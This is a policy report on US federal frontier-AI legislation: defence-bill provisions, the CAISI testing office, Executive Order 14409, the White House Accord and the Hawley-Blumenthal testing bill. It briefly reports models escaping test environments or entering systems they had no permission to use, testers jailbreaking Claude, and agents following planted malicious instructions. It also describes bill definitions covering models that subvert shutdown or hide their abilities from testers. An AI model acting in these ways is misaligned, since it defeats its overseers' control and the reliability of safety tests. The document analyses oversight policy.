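# US federal legislation on frontier AI safety, security testing and cybersecurity, in defence bills and on its own

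## What Congress is trying to regulate, and why defence bills carry so much of it

In recent years Congress has considered many measures that would require someone to test advanced AI systems, protect them from theft, or report when something goes wrong with them. Most of those that became law passed as part of the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the yearly law that sets policy and spending ceilings for the US military. Broader bills that would apply to AI companies whether or not they sell to the military have stalled.

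These measures mainly concern frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. A model that qualified three years ago may be ordinary today. Bills usually define the term by the computing power used in training, because a developer can measure that before anyone knows what the finished model can do. Training produces the model weights, a long list of learned numbers that determine how the model responds. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model on other machines, where the developer cannot monitor it, and can retrain it to remove its safeguards.

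### Three kinds of duty

Evaluation means testing a model for dangerous abilities or weaknesses. For example, testers might try to get a model to plan an attack on a power grid's computers, then record how far it gets. Testing done before a company releases the model is called pre-deployment evaluation. Some proposals assign testing to a government office, such as the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and others leave it to the developer or a private assessor.

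A duty to protect AI models covers theft and tampering. A developer might have to limit which employees can copy the weights, and check that nobody has slipped corrupted examples into the training data, an attack known as data poisoning. The defence act for fiscal year (FY) 2026 contains a mild version of this duty. It directs the head of the National Security Agency to write guidance on defending AI against theft or sabotage by hostile states, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026).

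Incident-reporting rules would require a developer that discovers that its weights have been stolen, for example, to tell a government office within a set number of days. Bills often call this a "critical safety incident", a term that can also cover a developer's loss of control over a model. The House and Senate committee versions of the FY2027 defence bill both included a narrower kind of reporting, on AI incidents and vulnerabilities inside the Pentagon (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, *The NDAA*, July 2026).

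None of these duties can replace the others. A model that passed every test before release poses a different risk once a thief has the weights and can retrain it. Neither testing nor security helps officials respond to a failure that nobody told them about.

### How a bill becomes law, and why most do not

After a member of either chamber introduces a bill, the chamber refers it to the committee that covers its subject. Committees receive far more bills than they can pursue, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to the Legislative Process in the U.S. Congress* (2025). The chair chooses which bills get a hearing, where witnesses speak for and against them. The chair also chooses which get a markup, where members vote on amendments and then on whether to send the bill to the full chamber. The chair can kill a bill without a vote by not acting on it.

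In the House, the majority party's leaders generally decide what reaches the floor. Most bills that get there go through a fast procedure that limits debate to 40 minutes, allows no amendments and requires a two-thirds vote. Most others come up under a special rule, which sets the terms of debate for that one bill. The Senate is slower. Ending debate there usually takes 60 of the 100 senators, so a minority can hold up a bill that has enough votes to pass.

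Both chambers must then pass identical text. They either send amended versions back and forth or appoint negotiators to a conference committee. Each chamber can accept or reject the committee's compromise but cannot amend it. The president has ten days, not counting Sundays, to sign or veto the bill. Overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in each chamber, and Congress rarely manages it.

All of this has to happen within a single two-year Congress. The current one, the 119th, ends in early January 2027, and any bill that has not become law by then dies, however far it has got. Its sponsor can reintroduce it in the next Congress, but it starts again at the committee stage. AI safety legislation is at a disadvantage in this system because the subject is new and technical, cuts across several committees, and has no existing programme that will expire if Congress does not act.

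### The defence bill as a vehicle

The NDAA follows an annual schedule, and many of the powers it gives the Pentagon (the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration also calls the Department of War) expire when the fiscal year ends on 30 September. The president's budget request starts the cycle in February, and the House and Senate Armed Services Committees usually have their own versions ready for markup by late April or May. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025) counts 64 consecutive fiscal years of enactment through FY2025, and the Senate Armed Services Committee's *FY26 NDAA Executive Summary* calls the FY2026 act the 65th.

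Once its text has been negotiated, a defence bill can pass quickly. For FY2026, the House put the negotiated text into an unrelated bill and passed it by 312 votes to 112 on 10 December 2025. The Senate agreed a week later by 77 to 20, and President Trump signed it the next day, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2026 NDAA*.

The annual defence bill began as a rider, a provision attached to a bill on another subject. Before 1961, construction was the only military spending that needed prior authorisation. In 1959 the Armed Services Committees added a provision to a construction bill that extended this requirement to planes, missiles and ships. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Authorization and Appropriations Bills* (2020), they hoped to regain some of the control over defence programmes that the Appropriations Committees then held alone.

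Members whose bills have stalled try to attach them to the annual defence bill because it passes every year. The many short titles that govinfo, the government's document service, lists for the FY2026 act include the Coast Guard Authorization Act and the Lumbee Fairness Act, which concerns a Native American tribe in North Carolina. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), in its text of 8 December 2026, has whole divisions on water projects and forests. Some of these additions have mattered a great deal. Basumallik and colleagues, writing for the Institute for Law & AI, point to the Nunn-Lugar programme against the spread of weapons from the former Soviet Union, which began as a proposed NDAA amendment, and to the FY2019 act's effective ban on government use of equipment from the Chinese company Huawei.

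Committee leaders help decide what gets into the defence bill. When a member of the House Armed Services Committee wants to offer an amendment on a subject that belongs to another committee, Armed Services typically asks for a letter in which that committee's chair waives the right to review it. Committee leaders' agreement also matters late in the process. In 2025 the White House pushed for the defence bill to include preemption of state AI laws, which would let federal law override them. Mike Rogers, the Alabama Republican who chairs House Armed Services, objected on procedure. According to the Washington Examiner's *AI regulation ban eludes White House despite defense bill push*, he said that additions go in when "the four corners of the committees of jurisdiction agree", and that here they did not. The four corners are the chair and the senior minority member of the relevant committee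 in each chamber. Jack Reed, the senior Democrat on Senate Armed Services, opposed the substance, calling it a giveaway to Big Tech. Negotiators dropped the provision shortly before the bill passed.

Tammy Baldwin, a Wisconsin Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, told Courier Newsroom that there were more appropriate vehicles for preemption, but that its backers "always look to attach it to something that they know will pass". Her committee has jurisdiction over AI policy, so safety rules face the same obstacle that stopped preemption. A duty on every frontier developer would need the agreement of the committee's leaders as well as the defence negotiators.

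A rule about what the Pentagon buys and does is much easier to pass because it falls within the Armed Services Committees' jurisdiction. Such a rule can still bind private companies, because the Pentagon can write conditions into its contracts. But a contract rule does not apply to a developer that sells nothing to the military, directly or through another contractor, however dangerous its model is.

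The NDAA's record of passing every year does not guarantee that it will pass again. The House passed its FY2027 bill on 22 July 2026 by only 216 votes to 212. Most Democrats voted no in protest at the war in Iran, and Senate Democrats had blocked the Senate version a week earlier for the same reason (Lee, 2026, *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*). House Republicans also arranged to attach a disputed voter-identification bill. On 8 December the House Armed Services Committee released a final text of 4,110 pages, while the Senate wanted to combine the NDAA with many other measures, including one to keep the government funded (Smith, 2026, *HASC Releases Final FY2027 NDAA*). As of 9 December, the two chambers had still not agreed on a compromise (Cole, 2026, *Competing defense bills emerge*). Any AI provision in the bill is at risk from these disputes, even though none of them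 is about AI.

### Money, duties and reports

The NDAA authorises spending but does not supply the money. An authorising law sets up or continues a programme and can recommend an amount for it. A separate appropriations act then allows the Treasury to pay. The House's defence bill opens with "To authorize appropriations", whereas the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Making appropriations for the Department of Defense* (2026), a draft from November, provides that "the following sums are appropriated, out of any money in the Treasury". The NDAA has been a fairly reliable guide to what the appropriators go on to fund, but Congress can still create an AI testing programme in law and provide no new money to hire testers.

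The duties also vary in force, although nearly all of them use the word "shall". The FY2026 act, for example, requires the Pentagon to change its procurement rules, or take similar action, so that AI contractors must follow security practices. A contractor that ignores those practices could put its contract at risk. The act also creates a committee of senior officials on advanced AI, whose procedural duties are to meet at least once every three months and to send Congress a report by 31 January 2027. These duties are weaker, because the main consequence of a thin report would be displeasure in Congress.

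Basumallik and colleagues worry that a committee of this kind, which has no staff or budget of its own, could turn into a box-checking exercise. They also think that one or a few persistent members, armed with letters and hearings, could keep it alive. That seems right, and it means that the value of a required report depends heavily on who in Congress wants to read it. (These reports from an agency to Congress are a different thing from the incident reports that some bills would demand of developers.)

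The Armed Services Committees publish a report alongside each bill, often with orders for Pentagon officials to do something by a certain date. These orders are not part of the law. A second Congressional Research Service *Defense Primer* (2025), on the structure of the NDAA, explains that they are not legally binding, though officials generally treat them as a mandate.

### An early example: the National AI Initiative Act of 2020

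Representatives Eddie Bernice Johnson, a Texas Democrat, and Frank Lucas, an Oklahoma Republican, introduced the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act as a standalone House bill in 2020, and the Senate had a related bill. The act became law as a division of the FY2021 NDAA, after Congress overrode President Trump's veto of the defence bill. The House voted 322 to 87 to override on 28 December 2020, and the Senate voted 81 to 13 on 1 January 2021. Because the AI provisions were part of the defence bill, the veto had blocked them too, and they became law through the votes for the whole bill. Inside Global Tech's *Provisions in the National Defense Authorization Act Signal the Importance of AI* (2021) called them the most substantial federal legislation on AI to date.

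The Act mostly organises the government's own work. Its text, now the *National Artificial Intelligence Initiative* (2020) chapter of the U.S. Code, requires the president to run a national initiative on AI research, with a coordinating office, a committee of federal agencies and a network of research institutes. An outside advisory committee must report at least every three years on subjects including progress toward artificial general intelligence, a fairly unusual subject for a statute in 2020. The initiative ends at the start of 2031, ten years after the law took effect. All of the funding depends on later appropriations, including support for the institutes and the $10 million authorised for an AI centre at the federal weather and oceans agency.

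The Act addresses safety only indirectly. The institutes may spend grant money on facilities where users can evaluate AI systems before deployment, but nothing obliges developers to bring their systems there. The Act also records a "sense of Congress", a formal opinion with no legal force, that AI research can carry safety and security risks. It asks the National Science Foundation to report on options for requiring a risk statement from applicants for research grants, but does not itself require one. Congress was firmer about the Pentagon's own purchases, and in another part of the same law ordered the department to take steps to ensure that the AI it acquires is developed ethically and responsibly, according to Stanford HAI's *Summary of AI Provisions from the National Defense Authorization Act 2021*.

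The Act's definition of artificial intelligence may be its most durable part. Later bills still borrow it, and according to AI Law Wiki's *National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020*, it applies across federal AI authorities. It covers any "machine-based system" that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions influencing real or virtual environments, to meet objectives that humans define. This includes film recommenders and spam filters as well as frontier models. A bill aimed only at frontier models therefore needs a further threshold, such as an amount of computing power, and the level Congress chooses determines which companies have to comply.

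## The federal testing centre and the bills to give it a legal basis

Several bills in Congress would give new work to CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing office. The Biden administration created the office without an act of Congress. It announced the office in November 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute, two days after President Biden signed a broad executive order on AI, and placed it inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST is mainly a measurement laboratory. It publishes technical standards that companies may adopt, and it has no general power to fine them or keep their products off the market.

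The institute therefore had to ask developers for access. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let it test major new models before and after release. Later that year the institute and its British counterpart tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and then OpenAI's o1. They measured how well the models handled biology, hacking and software development. They also tried to get around Claude's built-in safeguards with publicly known tricks, and in most cases they succeeded.

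President Trump revoked the Biden order in January 2025. The institute survived, but in June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), dropping the word "safety". He told it to concentrate on demonstrable risks, such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, and to examine foreign models as well as American ones. In September 2025 CAISI published an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. It found that agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were about twelve times as likely as agents built on American frontier models to follow malicious instructions planted by testers. CAISI could test these models without DeepSeek's permission because anyone can download their weights, but it needs the developer's permission to test an unreleased American model.

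In May 2026, Google, Microsoft and Elon Musk's xAI also agreed to let CAISI evaluate new models before release for cybersecurity, misuse and wider national security concerns, according to the Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* (2026). These agreements are voluntary, and CAISI has no legal power to demand a model if a developer decides not to share its next one.

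### The Future of AI Innovation Act

A statute would make the office harder to abolish. Lutnick could rename CAISI and change its priorities by announcement, and a later secretary could close it in much the same way. A statute could also authorise a budget, let the office pay more than normal government salaries, and define its job.

Senators Maria Cantwell, Todd Young, John Hickenlooper and Marsha Blackburn, two Democrats and two Republicans, introduced the first bill to give the testing centre a legal basis, the Future of AI Innovation Act, in April 2024. The Senate Commerce Committee approved it that July. In September the House Science Committee approved a related bill, under which the centre would have become the Center for AI Advancement and Reliability. Neither bill got a vote in its full chamber, and both expired when that Congress ended in January 2025.

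No floor vote defeated the bills, so the reasons they failed must partly be inferred. OpenAI and Anthropic were among more than 60 companies and groups that asked Congress in October 2024 to pass such a bill by the end of the year, so the leading AI companies were not the obstacle. But little time remained, the two chambers had different texts, and negotiators left the institute out of the FY2025 defence act, the obvious bill to add it to. Party politics probably mattered too. The institute was closely associated with the Biden order, which the Republican platform had promised to repeal. Once Trump had won the election, Republicans had little reason to make an institute created under Biden permanent just before they could reshape it themselves.

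The renaming removed some of that difficulty. The same four senators reintroduced the bill on 26 February 2026 as the U.S. Senate's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* (2026), which uses the Trump administration's name for the office. It would require NIST to establish CAISI within 90 days, with a mission "to assist the private sector and agencies in developing voluntary best practices" for assessing AI systems. The bill lists 17 functions, and the small office would have to spread its experts across all of them. Some concern frontier safety directly, such as supporting red-teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses) and helping developers defend their training systems against data poisoning. Others do not, including a list of high-priority occupations for AI training and a study of how the government could use AI against fraud.

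The bill would deny CAISI any new enforcement authority over developers, and the centre would assess systems using public information or material that companies volunteered. Material that companies marked as confidential would be exempt from freedom-of-information requests, and only the company and CAISI could access it. This should make developers more willing to share. Read literally, though, the access restriction would also prevent CAISI from passing a developer's confidential files to the National Security Agency (NSA) after an alarming test. The company could still choose to hand them over, and NIST could release aggregated data that did not identify anyone.

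The bill's most substantial new programme is a set of testbeds, facilities where researchers can run rigorous and repeatable tests. The Commerce and Energy Departments would have a year to set it up with the national laboratories. They would have to prioritise security vulnerabilities, including those connected with autonomous hacking and with chemical, biological and nuclear threats, and could use classified testbeds if necessary. Classified facilities matter because testers cannot safely check a model's knowledge of nuclear weapons on an ordinary office network. Developers could choose whether to submit their models. The programme would end after seven years, but the bill sets no end date for CAISI itself.

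The Energy Department would normally charge for its computers and experts, so the testbeds would depend on Commerce having money to pay. The bill's provisions on CAISI and the testbeds set no budget. On 4 June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft of a larger House proposal, the Great American AI Act, which does include funding. The law firm DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) lists the Senate bill among a dozen measures that the draft incorporates. According to Cybersecurity Dive, the draft would authorise $300 million for CAISI over FY2027 to FY2029 and let it hire "critical technical experts" at salaries above the usual government limits. It also includes the testbeds and a hackathon in which the public would test the models. For comparison, Congress set aside up to $10 million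 for the institute in FY2024.

Joining the larger package had a political drawback. The draft would also preempt some state AI laws for three years, as Kelley reported in *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (2026), and preemption divides Congress far more than a testing office does. On 25 June the House Science Committee approved a narrower alternative, an Obernolte bill that would put CAISI into law and authorise its funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Any of these measures still pending when this Congress ends will have to start again under the Democratic majority that takes over in January 2027. Chamber of Progress, a technology policy coalition, has already asked the new Congress to set AI safety standards, as Dille reported in *Tech policy coalition calls for new Congress to set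 AI safety standards* (2026).

### Executive Order 14409

The Trump administration has meanwhile built a second route for testing models before release, which CAISI is not in charge of. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, traces this route to April 2026, when Anthropic announced that its new model, Mythos, posed serious cyber risks. On 2 June Trump signed Executive Order 14409. Much of it concerns defending government networks, but section 3 deals with frontier models.

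The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave officials 60 days to set up a process for testing AI models' hacking abilities. They had to develop classified tests and set a threshold. The director of the NSA decides, after consulting other officials, whether a model crosses it and becomes a "covered frontier model". The developer can then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners". The government and the developer choose these partners together, so that organisations such as operators of critical infrastructure can use the model early to strengthen their defences. Drafts of the order had set 90 days of early access, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026).

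Developers do not have to take part. The order states that nothing in section 3 authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. The order does not mention CAISI. The Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency lead the work, and they must consult the Commerce Department, through NIST's director, among others. The work is narrower in scope than CAISI's because only hacking ability counts towards the threshold, so a model that was very good at designing pathogens but mediocre at hacking would fall outside it.

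The order did not require officials to publish the resulting framework, and they have kept it secret. The Center for American Progress wrote that the administration had reportedly finished it in early August but declined to publish it. On 9 September a group of advocates asked Trump to release it, in Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026). Some secrecy is reasonable, because if the NSA published its test questions, developers could train models to do well or badly on them, and attackers would learn which weaknesses interest the government most. That is not a reason to withhold the procedure, such as who may see an unreleased model and what they may do with it.

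The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) makes two more specific criticisms. The NSA both helps to set the threshold and decides which models cross it, so no outside expert can catch a mistake. The order also gives no criteria for trusted partners, even though they get early access to very powerful models. The federation proposes using federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, as assessors, and having NIST publish criteria for partners. Publishing criteria looks easy. Using outside assessors would add time to a process in which the government has at most 30 days with a model, although the centres already have secure facilities and work with the agencies concerned.

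An executive order is also easy to undo. Trump revoked Biden's AI order, and he or a successor could revoke this one.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's new term for AI. The White House now lists SpaceX in place of xAI. Microsoft, which had agreed to CAISI testing in May, did not sign.

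The Accord asks each company for four layers of control, as Mascellino described in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026). The company monitors its models during training and deployment for dangers such as biological threats and for attempts to break into other systems. An internal team checks that this monitoring works. An independent external auditor then assesses the controls, and a committee of the board of directors receives reports from everyone involved. The concern about break-ins arose because Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had all disclosed incidents in which models got out of their test environments or into systems they had no permission to use.

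The September text set no dates. After meeting the companies on 3 December, the White House published some, which Stan listed in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (2026):

| Deadline | What each company has agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up an in-house team to watch over the safety of its models |
| 31 December 2026 | Engage an outside auditor |
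| 31 December 2026 | Publish a dated plan for introducing technical safety controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Adopt basic standards of its own that the controls must meet |
| 31 January 2027 | Try to convene a committee of independent directors to check that it is keeping to the Accord |

The first deadlines are easy to meet, because a company can hire an auditor by 31 December without letting it examine anything. Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The last commitment is even weaker. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the White House as saying only that companies "will aim to" have the committee meet. The standards due on 31 January matter more, because an auditor needs something to measure a company against. But these standards are internal, so they could differ across all six companies.

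None of the four layers gives CAISI or any other government tester a role. According to Mascellino, Trump called the Accord morally binding and said that AI firms should police themselves. The Accord creates no new regulatory requirements, though its text says that turning the measures into law may eventually make sense. To do that, Congress would have to decide who chooses the auditors, what they may see and what happens when a company fails an audit.

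### A compulsory test that cannot stop a release

OpenAI has proposed that Congress make testing by CAISI compulsory. It published its blueprint for a federal framework on 2 June 2026, the day Trump signed the executive order. On 18 June the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, published Fatima Faisal Khan's provision-by-provision markup of the blueprint under the same title, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026).

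OpenAI wants Congress to start by making CAISI permanent, funding it and giving it access to classified computers. Once CAISI had enough expertise and staff, the most capable models would have to go through a CAISI evaluation before public release. CAISI could recommend changes to a model but could not block its release. The developer would publish CAISI's findings and its own response. If CAISI missed a deadline set in law, for example because it lacked staff or hardware, the developer could release the model without penalty.

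Khan objects that such a requirement constrains developers only as far as CAISI has the capacity to test their models. Suppose that two developers submit models in the same week and CAISI has enough staff to test one. If the first model does badly, its developer has to publish that finding and explain why it is releasing the model anyway. If the model later causes serious harm, the finding could count against the developer in court. The second developer is subject to the same requirement, but it waits for the deadline to pass and releases its model with no finding that it must publish or that could count against it later.

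The objection is right about overload, but it doesn't fully explain what is wrong with the design, because more capacity would not let CAISI stop a release. If a fully staffed CAISI found that a model gives real help to someone building a biological weapon, the developer could still release it the next day. Khan recognises this too. Publicity and the threat of lawsuits may deter a company from most bad releases, but they come too late for the worst harms, because paying damages after a catastrophe does not undo it.

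The blueprint partly answers the point about capacity, because the mandate would begin only when CAISI was ready and would cover only the most capable systems, with thresholds for deciding when an updated model needs a new test. But the blueprint does not specify who would decide that CAISI is ready. CAISI could also be ready one year and not the next, because Congress sets its funding annually and developers decide how many models to release.

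Khan puts the funding in the Great American AI Act draft at roughly $100 million a year, or about $20 million for each of the five or so frontier developers. Khan expects the money to go mainly on classified facilities and on experts whom AI companies also want to hire, rather than on computing time. Faster hiring rules, which OpenAI recommends, would not close the pay gap with those companies, though the House draft's higher salaries might narrow it. CAISI would also have to recruit many of its testers from the companies whose models they would then judge, and Khan notes that the blueprint proposes no conflict-of-interest rules for them.

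One of Khan's remedies is to give CAISI a limited extension when it runs out of time, instead of automatically permitting release. This seems a clear improvement, because a shortage of testers would then delay developers' releases by weeks and give them a reason to lobby for CAISI's budget. An administration could abuse the extension to hold up a company it disliked, so the limit would have to be firm.

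A government veto would address the other weakness. Eight days after OpenAI's blueprint, Anthropic proposed a framework under which the government could block or reverse the release of models that failed its tests. A veto also requires capacity, because an understaffed office that had to approve every model would delay safe models along with dangerous ones. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which would set up compulsory testing in the Energy Department, would carry that risk of delay.

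## The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act: no release without a government test

Senators have introduced two bills that would require testing of frontier models. The first would also have let the government block a model's release. Mitt Romney, a Utah Republican about to leave the Senate, introduced it on 19 December 2024 with four colleagues, including Jack Reed of the Armed Services Committee. That Congress ended two weeks later, so the bill had no real chance of passing. The second bill, from September 2025, covers many more risks but would not give the government the power to block a release.

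### The forerunner of December 2024

The U.S. Senate's *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* would have created an AI Safety Review Office in the Commerce Department. The office could have required tests only for chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber risks. The sponsors presented this narrow scope as a merit, describing the bill in *Romney, Reed, Moran, King, Hassan Introduce Legislation to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks* (Sen. Hassan's office) as one that "deals exclusively with" extreme risks to national security.

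The office would have designed the test and the developer would have run it, which FedScoop called a "take-home test". The test would have measured how much a model adds to a baseline of what a person could do without it. For a trained chemist, a model that works out why experiments keep failing adds a lot, while one that only repeats published chemistry papers adds little.

The developer would then have sent in its results. The office would have had 90 days to finish any review it opened, and could prohibit the release if the safeguards were too weak. The developer could ask for a second review or appeal to the Secretary of Commerce. Anyone who knowingly released a prohibited model could go to prison for up to ten years.

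The design had two weak points. A company that runs its own test can run it badly, by accident or on purpose, although the office could demand more material. The bill also set no waiting period. It required developers to test and to notify the office, but it made release illegal only after a prohibition and left any timetable to later regulations. Without such a regulation, a developer could have released a model the day after notifying the office.

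The bill would also have required developers to follow federal cybersecurity standards for protecting model weights. Chip sellers and cloud companies would have had to check the identity of foreign customers, and owners of very large data centres would have had to report the centres' locations. The Center for AI Policy's *CAIP Applauds the Romney-Led, Bipartisan Bill to Address Catastrophic AI Risks* called it the first federal bill to provide robust oversight of frontier systems.

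### One developer under the 2025 bill

Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* on 29 September 2025. It would apply to any AI system whose training took more than 10^26 operations, the basic calculations that chips perform.

A company training a model on 20,000 chips, each performing 400 trillion useful operations a second, would perform 8 × 10^18 operations a second in total. It would cross the threshold of 10^26 operations after about 145 days. If it rented the chips at $2 an hour each, the run would cost about $140 million.

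Larkspur's duties would begin before it crossed the threshold, because the Act's definition of a covered developer includes anyone "taking steps to initiate a training run" for a system above it. Larkspur would have to take part in a new evaluation programme, which the Energy Department must set up within 90 days of the Act becoming law. It would also have to hand over, on request, anything the Secretary of Energy needs for the programme, which could include the model's code, weights, training data and design details.

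The programme's staff would then test the model, in classified facilities if necessary. The Act calls for red teams with the expertise of sophisticated attackers, and for jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to ignore its safeguards) at least as good as those that real attackers are likely to use. Independent outsiders would also assess the model where feasible. Larkspur would receive a formal report of the results.

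The Act bans deployment only by a developer that has failed to take part or to hand over what the Secretary asked for. It does not let the department forbid a release because of what the report finds, even if the model hid some of its abilities from the testers and could help someone shut down a city's water supply. The text contains no safety criteria and no approval step, though some coverage suggested it did. Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025) said a model could not go to consumers until it met "required safety criteria", and Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025) referred to "testing and approval".

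If Larkspur refused to hand over the weights, it would face a fine of at least $1 million a day, even if it kept the model in-house. It would also be illegal for Larkspur to sell access to the model or publish its weights. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes the fine as high enough to hurt even the largest companies. That is doubtful at the minimum rate, which adds up to $365 million a year, or one per cent of revenue for a company that takes in $36.5 billion. But the Act sets no maximum, so a company that kept refusing could be fined much more.

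It is less clear what would happen if Larkspur handed everything over and the tests dragged on. The Act doesn't define "participate", and it sets no deadline for the department to finish, though the drafters could easily have copied the 90-day limit in Romney's bill. A Secretary who wanted to hold back a model could insist that Larkspur had not finished participating. Larkspur's lawyers could answer that the programme only has to "offer" testing, and that the company had accepted the offer. The Act provides no appeal, so a court would probably have to decide. This looks like the bill's most serious drafting flaw, because it could give the government an informal veto with no time limit and no stated grounds.

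| | 2024 bill | 2025 bill |
|---|---|---|
| Agency | New office in the Commerce Department | New programme in the Energy Department |
| Who runs the test | The developer, using the government's design | The government, with outside assessors where feasible |
| Risks | Chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear, cyber | Loss of control, deception, use by adversaries, threats to infrastructure, harm to civil liberties, competition and jobs |
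| Power to refuse a release | Yes, after a review | None stated |
| Time limit | 90 days for each review | None |
| Fines | Up to $1 million a day | At least $1 million a day |
| Money authorised | $50 million | None |

### The listed risks and the plan for permanent oversight

The testers would mainly collect data on how likely each model is to cause an "adverse AI incident". One kind is a loss-of-control scenario, which the Act defines in seven ways. The definitions cover alarming behaviour, such as a model subverting its own shutdown mechanism, but also everyday faults. A customer-service bot that grants a refund its operator had forbidden would count, because it "deviates from rules established by human designers or operators". This breadth does less harm than it would in a licensing law, because no result can block a release. But counting the refund and the disabled shutdown mechanism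 together would give Congress very little information, so the testers would have to grade incidents by severity.

The Act separately lists scheming, in which a model deceives the people in charge of it, for example by hiding what it can do. It also lists "a significant erosion of civil liberties, economic competition, and healthy labor markets". A red team cannot detect such erosion in a laboratory, because whether workers lose their jobs to a model, for example, depends on its price, how many employers buy it and what other work those workers can do.

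Within 360 days of enactment, the Secretary would have to send Congress a detailed plan for permanent federal oversight, and update it every year. In the plan, the Secretary would recommend standards, certification and licensing requirements, outline ways to monitor AI hardware and cloud computing automatically, and say whether oversight needs a new agency. If the department took its full 90 days to set up the programme, it would have about nine months of testing to base the first plan on. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

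Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2025), a post on a blog about industrial security rules, argues that the bill gives the Energy Department no formal oversight of developers but amounts to a "de facto regulatory scheme" that is certain to grow into active regulation. This is close to what the sponsors intend, since the Act's stated purpose is to supply the evidence on which Congress would base federal oversight. Congress would still have to pass another law to turn any recommendation into a licence requirement.

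The most disputed clause concerns artificial superintelligence, which the Act defines, roughly, as AI that can work alone for long periods, match or exceed people at most tasks and potentially change itself in ways that escape human control. If superintelligence seems likely to arise, the programme must propose ways to prevent or manage it, "including potential nationalization". *Reason* magazine called this ominous. In *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025), an analyst at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against building superintelligence, welcomed it as a sign of seriousness. The clause requires only proposals, which officials could already write without a new law, and would not let anyone take over a company.

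### Why make testing compulsory

Companies that voluntarily let CAISI test their models have the most reason to stop when they expect a bad result, and new competitors don't have to take part at all. Hawley made a mild version of this argument for mandatory testing in September 2026. He said in Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) that the administration was already doing some testing informally, and that he wanted to "firm it up so we know that it's going to be done".

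House Speaker Mike Johnson said of the companies the same day, "They can self-police, they can self-regulate." He added that a moratorium on AI development would make the United States lose its edge over China. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill is not a moratorium, so that argument applies to it only as far as testing causes delay. Self-policing also does not protect a careful company from a less careful rival that releases first.

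Some senators want a law for commercial reasons. In August 2026, the *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (Sen. Gillibrand's office, 2026) told the administration that a rigorous and predictable process for evaluating frontier models needs a basis in statute. The passage released by Sen. Warner's office (2026) warns that "opaque, case-by-case restrictions" on American models make Chinese ones look easier to rely on. This is a good answer to the claim that any rule helps China, since companies and their customers are also harmed by not knowing what the government will allow. The warning does not endorse Hawley's bill, though, and a test with no deadline would leave companies and customers with much the same uncertainty.

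Choosing the Energy Department has practical advantages. Its laboratories include Los Alamos and Sandia, which work on nuclear weapons, so it has staff with security clearances who can tell whether a model's answer about a bomb is dangerous or only sounds dangerous. It also runs some of the world's most powerful supercomputers. Sen. Luján's office made a similar case for a separate bipartisan bill, the TEST AI Act, which would combine the department's technical expertise with NIST's experience in managing AI risks.

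Lori Trahan, who co-sponsors a rival House bill, prefers the Commerce Department. She wants responsibility for AI safety "out in the open where the public can see it" and not inside the national security apparatus. Which department is better depends largely on the risk. The Energy Department seems better suited to handling risks from nuclear and other weapons, where secrecy is unavoidable. It has no comparable advantage in judging harm to civil liberties or the job market, which people identify partly through public argument.

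### Delay, secrecy and the advantage to large companies

Reason quotes Dean Ball, a senior fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, calling the bill "a federally mandated veto point on the future of AI". The magazine argues that time spent satisfying the government is time lost in the race with other countries. The supporters' best reply is that a developer that cooperates cannot fail. But Ball's description is more accurate than it first appears, because the bill sets no deadline, and its lack of funding makes the problem worse. A shortage of testers could hold models up indefinitely, whereas under OpenAI's blueprint it would let them through untested.

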